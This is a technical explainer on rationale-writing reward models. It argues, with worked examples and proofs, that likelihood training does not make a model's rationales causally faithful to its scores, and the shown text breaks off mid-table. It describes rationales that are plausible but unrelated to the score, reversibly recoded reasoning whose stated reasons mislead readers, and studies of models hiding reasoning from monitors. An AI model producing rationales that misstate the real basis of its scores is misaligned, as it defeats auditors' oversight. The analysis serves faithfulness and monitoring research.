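# Why maximising score likelihood over latent rationales does not guarantee causally faithful rationales

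## Reward models that write a rationale before they score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks responses to a prompt. Developers train it on preference labels, which record the response that a person, or a stronger model standing in for one, judged better. They mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a procedure that adjusts a language model towards responses people prefer. People cannot grade every response during this training, so the reward model grades them instead. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares its role to that of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers must learn the reward from human preferences. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate responses, and in both uses flaws in the scores carry over into the behaviour selected.

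Some reward models write a rationale, a passage of text about the responses, before they score them. The rationale reads like the reasoning behind the score, but the score may depend on something else, even when it is accurate and the rationale is sensible. These models are usually trained to raise the probability of the observed label, which does not rule this out.

### How preference labels become probabilities

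Suppose the owner of a bicycle workshop asks a language model for an advertisement of at most 60 characters, and the model returns two candidates:

- Response A: "Flat tyre? We fix it while you wait." (36 characters)
- Response B: "Flat tyre? Our friendly experts will have you rolling again in minutes!" (71 characters)

Response B is livelier, but it exceeds the limit by 11 characters. An annotator therefore prefers A, and the dataset gains one label, A over B.

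A reward model gives each response a number, $r_A$ and $r_B$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns the two numbers into the probability that a judge prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

With $r_A = 1.2$ and $r_B = 0.2$, the difference is 1 and the probability of the observed label is 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which here is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Both depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to each score changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 means little by itself.

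The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings of several responses. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If we add a Response C that scores −0.8, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. With only two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The label records only that the annotator preferred A, not that the character limit was the reason. A reward model that favours shorter text therefore fits this pair as well as one that checks the limit.

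### Three designs

The default reward model design produces a score and no text. Developers attach a small linear layer, or "head", to a language model to convert the model's internal state at the last token into one number. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* that any reasoning a comparison needs must then happen inside a single pass through the network.

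Other developers have a language model write its verdict as text. They give the model the prompt, both responses and instructions for judging, and it writes an explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format, such as a single letter for the better response or a grade like 3 out of 5. Practitioners call this "LLM-as-a-judge", or a generative reward model when they train the model for the job. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes a variant, GenRM, in which the prompt asks whether an answer is correct and the probability of the word "Yes" is the score.

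The remaining design, which matters most here, combines the two. The model writes a rationale, and a numerical head then uses it to compute the score. Ankner and colleagues built an early version, CLoud. Given a prompt and one response, CLoud writes a critique of the response, and its reward head computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. To train it, they first had a much larger model (Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct) write critiques and trained CLoud to imitate them. They then trained the head on critiques CLoud wrote itself, because those are what the head receives in use.

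A number can express smaller differences than a verdict in words can, and it converts directly into a probability. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared a numerical head with scores that a model writes out as text, giving both the same preceding context. The numerical head agreed markedly better with the true ranking.

### Why developers want the rationale

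One reason to have a reward model write a rationale first is accuracy. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, Ankner and colleagues found that CLoud beat score-only models by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. The gain can be far larger on difficult comparisons. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content despite differences in style. On its hard portion, Lee and colleagues measured 61.6 per cent accuracy for a score-only model and 81.3 per cent for their own model, which reads a rationale. On the easy portion, the score-only model did better, with 86.7 per cent against 83.5. These figures come from a single training run, so the small gap deserves less weight than the large one. The pattern makes sense for a pair like the two advertisements, where the livelier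 text has a fault that takes counting to find.

The other reason for a written rationale is that it gives people something they can check, which a bare score of 0.2 for Response B does not. If the rationale includes the sentence "Response B runs to 71 characters and breaks the limit of 60", a reader can count the characters, and someone who disagrees with the score has a specific claim to dispute.

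A developer who wants accuracy needs only a rationale that improves the prediction, by whatever means, but an auditor needs one that states the reasons behind the score. The benchmark gains are evidence that the rationales improve prediction, but not that they state those reasons, because accuracy figures don't show which property of the text caused the improvement.

### Writer, scorer and the causal graph

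Some notation makes the problem easier to state. Let $x$ be the input, meaning the prompt together with the responses. Let $z$ be the rationale and $y$ the label. The writer is the model, or the part of a model, that produces $z$ from $x$. The scorer is the model, or the part of a model, that turns $x$ and $z$ into a score or a label probability. In CLoud the two are heads on one shared network; other developers use separate networks. Researchers call $z$ "latent" because the training data contain $x$ and $y$ but no rationale. (The word has another sense in *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), where it refers to judging in a compressed form that is not text.)

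The causal graph of such a model has three arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second when everything else is held fixed.

- From $x$ to $z$: the writer produces the rationale from the prompt and the responses.
- From $z$ to the score: the scorer reads the rationale.
- From $x$ to the score: the scorer also reads the prompt and the responses for itself.

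The last arrow is the direct path, and it causes much of the difficulty. A scorer that sees both advertisements can estimate their lengths, or react to the exclamation mark in Response B, without using the rationale. A score-only model has only this path, and a judge that gives its verdict in text has it too, because the prompt and responses are still in its context when it writes the verdict.

The label $y$ is not part of this graph. The annotator preferred A after reading the two advertisements and never saw a rationale, so $z$ had no part in causing $y$. A rationale can still help predict the label, and it may happen to state the annotator's reason for choosing A.

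### What causal faithfulness means

One rationale for the pair reads, "Response B runs to 71 characters, over the limit of 60. Response A keeps to it." An auditor of the reward model could ask three questions about it. Does the score depend on the rationale, so that a different text would have led to a different score? Does the score depend on the reasons stated there, here the broken limit? Does the rationale report how the writer reached its view? The answer to one question can be yes while the answer to another is no, as four possible mechanisms behind the same text show.

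| What happens inside the model | Score relies on the rationale | Score relies on the stated reasons | Rationale reports the writer's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer counts characters. The scorer ignores the text and favours the shorter response. | No | No | Yes |
| The writer counts characters. The scorer marks down whichever response the text names first. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The exclamation mark turns the writer against B, and the writer then cites the limit. The scorer marks B down for breaking the limit. | Yes | Yes | No |
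| The writer counts characters. The scorer marks B down for breaking the limit. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rationale is causally faithful when the score depends on it through the reasons a reader would take from it. The bottom two rows meet this definition. Whether the rationale reports the writer's grounds is a separate question about the arrow from $x$ to $z$, not the scorer. An auditor will often care about that too, because in the case with the exclamation mark, the same writer may fault a response that keeps to the limit for some other reason.

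Simple edits distinguish some of these mechanisms. Swapping the order of the two sentences leaves the reasons intact, so a score that changes after the swap depends on something besides the reasons. Changing the text so that Response B is 51 characters long, within the limit, removes the reason but barely changes the wording.

When Ankner and colleagues trained CLoud's reward head on the larger model's critiques instead of CLoud's own, the responses it picked from 16 candidates won less often against a reference model, by 3.31 percentage points at the smaller size and 1.56 at the larger. The switch should have had little effect on a head that ignored critiques, so the drop suggests that the score relies on them. This evidence is indirect because the head shares a network with the part of the model that writes the critiques. It also doesn't show whether the score depends on the critiques'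 arguments or on their phrasing.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility and correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. They warn that a text generator trained on example explanations may become plausible with no guarantee of faithfulness. This description fits CLoud's first training stage, in which the model imitates a stronger model's critiques. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can give an objectively valid argument and still be unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. An incorrect rationale can also be faithful. If the rationale wrongly put Response B's advertisement at 95 characters and the scorer marked B down for it, the rationale would still be causally faithful.

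Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests examine only a model's outputs, so they measure whether those outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), validation is still an open problem, and the results of different proxies can vary with the task and the model. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection applies most directly to claims about the writer's grounds, which are internal. It has less force against a claim that the score relies on the rationale, because the score is an output and an experiment can settle whether editing the rationale changes it.

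### History: rationales as latent variables

Learning rationales without examples of them predates today's language models. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one network to select a few words from a beer review and another to predict the reviewer's ratings from those words alone. They had no labels for which words to select and treated the rationale as a latent variable. For ratings of appearance, 96 per cent of the selected words fell in sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model write a rationale and an answer, then trained it on the rationales that ended in the correct answer. This raised accuracy on a test of common-sense questions to 72.5 per cent, against 60.0 for the same model trained to answer directly. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable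 Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) made the probabilistic interpretation explicit. Their method, TRICE, aims to maximise the probability of the correct answer averaged over all the rationales the model might write. They describe STaR as a biased approximation to this that gives too little weight to difficult examples. By 2026 the approach had reached reward models. Lee and colleagues treat the rationale as the latent variable, and *EvoLM* (2026) does the same with a written list of judging criteria. Zelikman and colleagues had cautioned that tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as binary decisions, yield many poor rationales, and that filtering out the bad reasoning was an open problem. The same problem arises for reward models trained on preferences between two responses, because each label is a binary decision that a guess matches half the time.

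## What the likelihood objective rewards and what it leaves open

A reward model of this kind has to learn from each label both what to write about the responses and how to score them given that text. One number can train both, because both affect the probability of the label. Suppose the writer produces one of two rationales for the two advertisements, with equal chances. The scorer gives the observed label, A over B, a probability of 0.9 after reading one rationale and 0.3 after reading the other.

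A developer can combine these figures in two ways. Averaging the probabilities and then taking the logarithm gives log 0.6, or −0.51. Taking each logarithm and then averaging gives −0.65. In general form, the two calculations are

$$\text{marginal objective} = \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\,p(y \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

$$\text{Jensen bound} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

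The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}$ stands for the average over the rationales the writer might produce for the input $x$. The logarithms are natural, so values are in nats, and a value of 0 would mean that the model gave every observed label a probability of 1.

The marginal objective is the obvious target because it measures the probability that the writer and scorer together give to the label. But it averages over every text the writer could produce. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that samples do not give an unbiased estimate of its gradient, so they maximise the Jensen bound instead. This bound never exceeds the marginal objective because the logarithm is concave. Lee and colleagues do the same for their reward model.

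Tang and colleagues show that the gap between the two objectives equals a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The two distributions are the writer's distribution over rationales and the same distribution reweighted by the probability each rationale gives the label. The gap is zero when every rationale the writer might produce gives the label the same probability. Tang and colleagues also use a tighter bound, which averages the label probabilities of $n$ sampled rationales before taking the logarithm and approaches the marginal objective as $n$ grows.

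In all of these versions, the writer receives only the input. Some methods, such as the one in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also give a writer the correct answer during training, so the independence argument below does not hold for them.

### A ceiling that the rationale cannot raise

Raters disagree, so no model can predict every label with certainty. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the share of raters who would give the label $y$ to the input $x$. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ measures the disagreement that remains once the input is known:

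$$H(Y \mid X) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_y P(y \mid x) \log P(y \mid x)$$

Averaged over the data distribution, neither objective can exceed $-H(Y \mid X)$. The proof is short.

1. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for $\mathbb{E}_z[p(y \mid x, z)]$, the probability that the whole system gives to $y$. For any input these probabilities sum to 1, so $q$ is an ordinary prediction.
2. For one input, the marginal objective averaged over raters is $\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x)$.
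3. Adding and subtracting $\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log P(y \mid x)$ turns this into $-H(Y \mid X = x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)$.
4. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The marginal objective therefore peaks at $-H(Y \mid X)$, when the system's probabilities equal the raters' shares.
5. The Jensen bound never exceeds the marginal objective, so it has the same ceiling.

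$H(Y \mid X)$ does not depend on the rationale, so a score-only model has the same ceiling. The ceiling applies to the data distribution, so a model can still exceed it on a finite training set by overfitting, in this case memorising the labels.

### Why the rationale adds no information about the label

The writer produced $z$ from $x$ alone, and the annotator chose $y$ without ever seeing $z$. Once $x$ is fixed, the two are therefore independent:

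$$P(y \mid x, z) = P(y \mid x), \qquad H(Y \mid X, Z) = H(Y \mid X)$$

A rationale that points out a broken character limit adds no information to the input, because the limit is already in the prompt and the 71 characters are already in Response B. The writer has only worked out the violation and written it down. *Data Checklist* (2024), which proposes tests for datasets, makes the general point that a feature computed from the input creates no new information and can only make the existing information easier to use. A rationale can therefore help only by doing computation that the scorer could not do alone.

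A scorer with unlimited computation would not need a rationale, because it could compute $P(y \mid x)$ from the prompt and the responses alone and reach the highest achievable likelihood.

For the Jensen bound, independence gives a sharper result. Averaging over labels and rationales together, for one input, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] = -H(Y \mid X = x) - \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

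The bound reaches the ceiling only if, after every rationale the writer might produce, the scorer assigns each label a probability equal to the share of raters who chose it. So at the optimum, sampling a new rationale for the same input does not change the label probabilities.

That constraint covers only the texts the writer produces. If an auditor edits a rationale into something the writer would never write, neither objective determines how the scorer will respond. Two scorers could reach the same optimum even if one ignores the edit and the other reverses its preference.

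The independence is exact for inputs the writer has not trained on. If the writer has trained on an input's label, it may have memorised that label, and its next rationale for the input could then depend on it. Lee and colleagues train for a single pass over their data, so this could happen only if the data contained duplicates or near-duplicates.

### Five systems, one pair of advertisements

Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer Response A and 20 per cent prefer B, perhaps because some care more about charm than the limit. The ceiling for this input is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.500 nats.

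| System | Marginal objective | Jensen bound |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer ignores the rationale and gives A 80% from the advertisements alone. | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| The writer states "A, 80% sure" at first glance, and the scorer copies it. | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| The writer reasons its way to 80%, and the scorer follows the reasons. | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| The writer draws its verdict at random, 80/20, and the scorer copies it outright. | −0.500 | −∞ |
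| The writer draws its verdict at random, 80/20, and the scorer gives that verdict 95%. | −0.503 | −0.994 |

The top three rows describe models that work very differently, and only the one that follows the reasons has a causally faithful rationale. More data would not distinguish them, because each already achieves the best possible value on both objectives.

The random writer produces a confident case for A 80 per cent of the time and a confident case for B otherwise. If the scorer copies the verdict, the whole system gives A a probability of 80 per cent, so the marginal objective reaches its maximum. The Jensen bound for the same system is minus infinity, because some rationales give the observed label a probability of zero. Verdict and label agree 68 per cent of the time, so if the scorer instead gives the stated verdict a probability of 95 per cent, the bound is 0.68 log 0.95 + 0.32 log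 0.05, or about −0.994.

Such a writer is more plausible than it may seem. Phan and colleagues derive their method for the case where the rationale fixes the answer, for instance by ending with "The answer is (a)", so the probability of a label given the rationale is always 0 or 1. This suits questions with one correct answer. If raters split 80/20, however, the best writer under the same setup would draw its verdict at random in those proportions.

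At the optimum of the Jensen bound, the score for a given pair of advertisements cannot depend on which rationale is sampled, which is a useful property in a reward model. But the writer can still settle on a verdict before doing any reasoning. If the random writer argues for A every time instead, the bound improves from −0.994 to −0.640, and it reaches −0.500 once the scorer lowers the probability it gives the verdict from 95 to 80 per cent. The scorer could also reach −0.500 by learning to ignore the verdict, and neither route improves the reasoning.

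Tightening the bound with more samples reduces the penalty for random verdicts. With four samples, the number Tang and colleagues used, the random writer and the 95 per cent scorer get about −0.612, which is much closer to the ceiling than the −0.994 they get with one sample.

A faithful system can also get a worse Jensen bound than one whose scorer never reads the rationale. Suppose the writer counts the characters but reverses the comparison one time in ten, and the scorer follows the rationale, giving A 80 per cent after a correct comparison and 20 per cent after a reversed one. The bound is then about −0.584, which is lower than that of the system whose scorer ignores the rationale.

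The logarithm matters for calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match the actual shares. Some developers reward the probability of the correct answer without taking its logarithm. In the example, the average reward would then be 0.2 + 0.6$q$, where $q$ is the probability given to A. This is highest at $q$ = 1, as if no rater preferred B. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares both rewards on mathematics problems. Models trained on plain probabilities did far worse on log-likelihood than models trained on log-probabilities, although both answered correctly about equally often. Developers who want scores that behave like probabilities therefore have good reason to keep the logarithm. But calibration is no evidence of faithfulness, because all three systems at the top of the table are perfectly calibrated.

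### One training step

So far the comparison has been between finished systems. What a writer learns along the way depends on what each training step reinforces.

Sampling text is not differentiable, so developers train the writer with a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. In Lee and colleagues' version, the writer produces eight rationales for each input, and the reward for each is the log-probability that the scorer assigns to the observed label given that rationale. A rationale's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The update raises the probability of rationales with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Four rationales are enough to illustrate the update, and the observed label is again A over B.

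| Rationale | Label probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasons: "B runs to 71 characters and breaks the limit of 60." | 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.44 |
| Bad reasons, right verdict: "A is better because only A mentions a tyre." | 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.44 |
| Careful, wrong verdict: weighs offer, tone and clarity at length, overlooks the limit and prefers B. | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.07 |
| Filler: "Both responses deserve careful consideration." | 0.7 | −0.36 | +0.19 |

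Both advertisements open with "Flat tyre?", so the claim about the tyre is false, yet the update reinforces it exactly as much as it does the correct claim about the limit. The update also reinforces the filler, because the scorer's prediction without guidance happens to be better than the group's average. The filler's advantage depends on the other rationales in the group, and would have been −0.19 if the careful rationale had also led to 0.9.

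Other estimators change the size of the advantages or weights, but the first two rationales still tie. Tang and colleagues compare each rationale with the average of the others instead of the whole group, which multiplies every advantage here by 4/3. For the marginal objective, Phan and colleagues show that the gradient weights each rationale by its probability given the observed label. If the four rationales were equally likely before the label was observed, those weights would be 0.33, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.26. The tie remains because the rationale affects the reward only through the label probability, so any two texts with the same label probability receive the same reward, whatever they contain.

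A competent scorer may not give both texts 0.9, because it has both advertisements as input and checking a claim about a tyre is easier than coming up with the right reason unaided. A scorer that starts from a well-trained language model may well give the false rationale about 0.75, in which case the sound one gets a higher reward. This benefit is probably common early in training, but it comes from what the scorer learned beforehand. If bad and good reasons lead to the right verdict equally often, training the scorer only on labels does not reward it for continuing to distinguish them.

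The scorer's own update may weaken the link between the rationale and the scores. For a pair of responses, each correction to the scores is proportional to one minus the label probability. In this example, that factor is 0.1 after each of the two rationales that led to 0.9, 0.3 after the filler, and 0.8 after the careful rationale that preferred B. The largest correction therefore trains the scorer to favour A despite a rationale that prefers B. This is sometimes appropriate, because the rationale can be wrong. But a scorer that can judge the advertisements directly could satisfy many such corrections by giving rationales less weight overall.

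### Any reversible code earns the same likelihood

Neither objective depends on the words meaning what they ordinarily mean. Let $g$ be a reversible recoding, a rule that turns every text into another text from which the original can be recovered. Replace the writer with one that produces $g(z)$ wherever it would have produced $z$, and replace the scorer with one that undoes $g$ before scoring. Then

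$$p_{\text{new}}\big(g(z) \mid x\big) = p(z \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{new}}\big(y \mid x, g(z)\big) = p(y \mid x, z)$$

Every term in both averages keeps its value and its weight, so both objectives stay exactly where they were.

Suppose $g$ exchanges the phrases "over the limit" and "within the limit". The rationale now reads, "Response B runs to 71 characters, within the limit of 60", and the scorer gives B a lower score because of it. The score depends on the rationale as much as before, but a reader would infer the opposite reason. *Conditional probing* (2021), which studies what can be predicted from a network's internal representations, states the general result that two representations connected by a one-to-one mapping are equally useful if the predictor can be any function. A real scorer cannot undo every code, such as strong encryption, but a scorer trained on the two exchanged phrases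 would learn them as easily as the originals.

Something other than the likelihood has to tie a rationale's words to their meaning, and the main candidate is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict human text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a model predicts human text best by using words as people use them, so its own written reasoning should begin with ordinary meanings. They add that this argument weakens as other training incentives grow relative to this one. They judge that reasoning training has so far shaped the text less than pretraining has, but that this may change if developers greatly scale up reasoning training.

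The type of training matters too. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define when written tokens count as rooted in natural language. The model must have learned the tokens in pretraining, developers must not have added new ones without a human meaning, and no gradient may pass back through the tokens from later computation. They consider such gradients especially risky because the resulting changes need not correspond to anything people understand, whereas reinforcement learning searches mostly among texts that pretraining already made likely. A writer trained with a policy gradient meets the condition on gradients. But their definition counts tokens as rooted even when reinforcement learning has made the reasoning illegible in practice.

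Developers can also add a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, usually a small coefficient times the KL divergence between the trained and pretrained models. Recoding does change this penalty, because the pretrained model would rarely describe 71 characters as within a limit of 60. Lee and colleagues report such a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, for the models they compare against, but state none for their own.

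The penalty measures how unusual the text is, not whether the score follows its reasons. Suppose the pretrained model opens its rationale with either advertisement equally often, and the writer learns always to open with the one it prefers. The text stays fluent and unremarkable, and the KL divergence rises by log 2, or 0.69 nats. At a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty rises by only 0.0007, so even a tiny gain in likelihood would outweigh it. A larger coefficient would discourage this, but in experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, KL penalties reduced performance while preserving the written reasoning.

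### When the scorer needs the written steps

Real scorers are limited in what they can compute from the input, although the argument against the objective has so far assumed a scorer without such limits. When a scorer can't work out the score from the input alone, training on likelihood does reward rationales that help it predict the score.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to measure this. They begin with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer is able to use, for example all networks of a certain size. The observer's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can achieve:

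$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

The usable information in $X$ is how much seeing $X$ lowers this loss. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to standard information theory. Otherwise, computation can create usable information. The paper's example is an intercepted encrypted message. In the standard theory, the message is as informative as the plain text, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it.

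For a reward model, the quantity of interest is what the rationale adds to an input the scorer already has:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z)$$

*Conditional probing* estimates a quantity of this type by comparing a predictor that sees a baseline and a representation with one that sees the baseline and a row of zeros. The equivalent here is to train one scorer with rationales and another with blanks, then compare their losses. By the independence argument, the difference is always zero in the standard theory, but the usable version can be positive.

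Suppose there are many pairs of advertisements in which either response may be the one that breaks the limit, and 80 per cent of raters prefer the one that keeps to it. A scorer that cannot count can do no better than even odds, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.693 nats. With a rationale from a writer that counts correctly and reports the result, the scorer reaches −0.500, so the rationale supplies 0.193 nats of usable information. Even a writer that gets the comparison backwards one time in ten now helps, raising the scorer's result to −0.584. Here the objective does reward the writer for counting accurately.

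Brown-Cohen and colleagues approach the question of how often scorers are in this position through the architecture of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To feed a result from a late layer back into an early one, the model has to write a token and read it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the written text. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of basic operations between two points a person can interpret. For a network with $L$ layers, internal vectors of size $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens, it grows as $L(\log T + \log D)$. If the model reasoned in hidden vectors instead of words, that figure would be multiplied by the number of hidden reasoning steps.

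This is a serious argument for written reasoning, with some experimental support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite studies in which models that could only succeed by reasoning in writing struggled to hide that reasoning from a monitor. The argument also looks likely to hold for now. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth, by their own measure, has grown slowly across open-weight models, and they quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4.

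The argument covers only some of the comparisons that reward models make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on depth for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, that run from 4,490 operations at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion. A circuit can add 71 numbers in 7 levels by adding them in pairs, so comparing the lengths of two advertisements fits easily within these bounds. A particular scorer may still not have learned to count without help, but the architecture does not force it to write the count out. The architecture is far more likely to require written reasoning when judging a response means following a long proof or tracing a program than when raters care about tone.

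Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw roughly this division when they rewarded log-probabilities. The written reasoning became shorter at first in every setting. It later grew back on mathematics problems with checkable answers, but stayed very short on long-form answers, where the models performed about as well as ones fine-tuned to answer without reasoning. The paper offers hypotheses for the difference but no settled explanation. Preference labels are short, like the checkable answers, but often concern overall quality, like the long-form tasks, so it is hard to predict which pattern a reward model would follow.

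Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, state that a latent rationale is useful when going straight from input to answer is harder to model than going from input to rationale and then from both to the answer. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, quantify this general condition for a simplified model. They treat reasoning as a chain of $T$ probabilistic steps from one state to another, and ask how many worked examples a simple counting rule needs to reliably predict the final state.

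Whether writing out the steps reduces the number of examples needed depends mainly on whether the steps repeat the same rule. If they do, each worked example shows the rule $T$ times, and the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to $1/T$. If each step follows its own rule, no such reduction is guaranteed. The number of examples then grows with the inverse square of the margin, which is the gap between the most likely next state and the runner-up. In one two-step case, the smallest margin within a step is 0.4, while the margin from start to finish is 0.24. On that factor alone, predicting the end directly takes about 2.8 times as many examples. In another case, the figures are 0.2 and 0.28, and writing out the steps takes about twice as many. Noise in the steps tends to favour writing them out, since it usually shrinks the margin from start to finish faster than the margin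 at each step.

By analogy, counting characters is a good candidate for written reasoning because it applies one rule repeatedly. Judging whether an advertisement is honest, clear and persuasive takes a different skill for each quality, so the theory gives less reason to expect written reasoning to help there. The analogy is loose because Wang and colleagues study how a model uses examples when answering, not how training on labels shapes a writer. They also assume that the written steps are the real intermediate states, so their analysis cannot show whether a trained writer's steps would be genuine.

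Even when the steps are genuine and the writer needs them, the scorer needs only the conclusion. The writer may have to count to 71 in writing to determine which advertisement keeps to the limit. But in the example with many pairs, the final word of the rationale, "A" or "B", supplies the full 0.193 nats. A scorer that reads that word and skips the count reaches −0.500, the same as one that follows every line. If an auditor changed 71 to 51 in the count but left the final word alone, the score from the scorer that skips the count would not change.

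## A reward model trained this way and what its results show

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues published LatentRM, a reward model trained on the Jensen bound. Their results show that such a model can be accurate, especially in mathematics, but provide much less evidence about whether its scores depend on its rationales.

### From template to score

The writer receives the prompt and all the candidate responses at once (two to eight responses in the training data). Following a template, it identifies the task type and lists criteria in order of priority. For example, a correct final answer ranks above good presentation in a reasoning task. It then evaluates each response against the criteria, and the instructions encourage comparisons and quotations. Finally, it writes a score from 0.0 to 10.0 for each response, with no ties.

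These written scores are not the model's output. The scorer starts as a copy of the writer, except that a linear head with random initial weights replaces the layer that predicts words. It reads the prompt, the responses and the rationale, and the head computes a score for response $i$ from the scorer's internal state just before the written score for that response:

$$s_i = w^\top h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the internal state and $w$ is a set of weights that all responses share. The Plackett–Luce model converts the scores into the probability of the observed ranking. If the label contains ties, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the strict rankings consistent with it.

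The network processes text from left to right, so each state can reflect only the text before it. Suppose the writer gives the two bicycle advertisements 8.1 for A and 5.4 for B. The head scores A from a state before both numbers and B from a state between them. The head therefore cannot copy the written score of the response it is scoring, but it can use the written scores of earlier responses, including seven when it scores the last response in a list of eight.

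Hiding the current number may not matter much, because at the start of training the scorer's state at that point is identical to the one from which the writer predicts the number. The score can also still depend directly on the input.

### The case for a shared objective

Lee and colleagues object to two features of earlier reward models that combine a critique with a numerical head. Many of these models learn from a fixed set of critiques, which resemble the model's own critiques less and less as training changes the model. The critique and the score also have separate training objectives. *MM-RLHF* (2025), for example, trains a reward model for text and images on the sum of a critique loss and a scoring loss. The critique loss measures how well the model reproduces annotated critiques, so it does not reward a critique for making the score more accurate.

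To test the alternative, Lee and colleagues built a multitask baseline with the same kind of writer and scorer. The baseline's scorer also learns from the Plackett–Luce likelihood, but its writer is rewarded for the accuracy of its written scores. The reward is Kendall's τ, the share of response pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it ranges from −1 to 1. In the example, the baseline's writer would get the full reward for writing 8.1 and 5.4, whether or not its evaluation helped the scorer. LatentRM's writer is rewarded for evaluations that help the scorer, even if the written scores are wrong.

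This ties the rationale to the score more closely than two separate rewards do, but it favours any text that helps the scorer, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

*Reasoning to Rank* (2026) describes a recommendation system with a structure similar to LatentRM's. A language model reasons about the items, a head scores them, and a policy gradient trains both parts through a Plackett–Luce model. The reward is how useful the resulting ranking is to the user, whereas LatentRM uses the log-probability of a label.

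Each LatentRM training step uses 128 inputs and updates both the writer and the scorer. The scorer's learning rate is five times the writer's, and Lee and colleagues found that the scorer did not need to be trained first. A rationale that breaks the required format receives an advantage one point below the lowest advantage of any valid rationale in its group.

### Data and results

Lee and colleagues started both parts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They ran each experiment with one random seed because training is expensive.

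Lee and colleagues started with 80,000 examples from five datasets. They trained small networks to predict the labels from surface features of the text and discarded the 40 per cent of examples that these networks predicted best, leaving 43,201 for training and 4,799 for testing. The filter makes it harder for a model to succeed on surface features alone. The test set was filtered too, which may put a score-only model at a disadvantage, since Lee and colleagues argue that such models depend on those features.

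The generative judge in the table uses the same template, but its output is the scores it writes, and it is trained with reinforcement learning to improve their Kendall's τ. The first five rows report Kendall's τ on the test set, and the last two report percentage accuracy on outside benchmarks. PPE Correctness is a set of difficult prompts whose responses are either correct or incorrect.

| Test | Score-only model | Generative judge | Multitask baseline | LatentRM |
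|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.649 | 0.586 | 0.655 | 0.662 |
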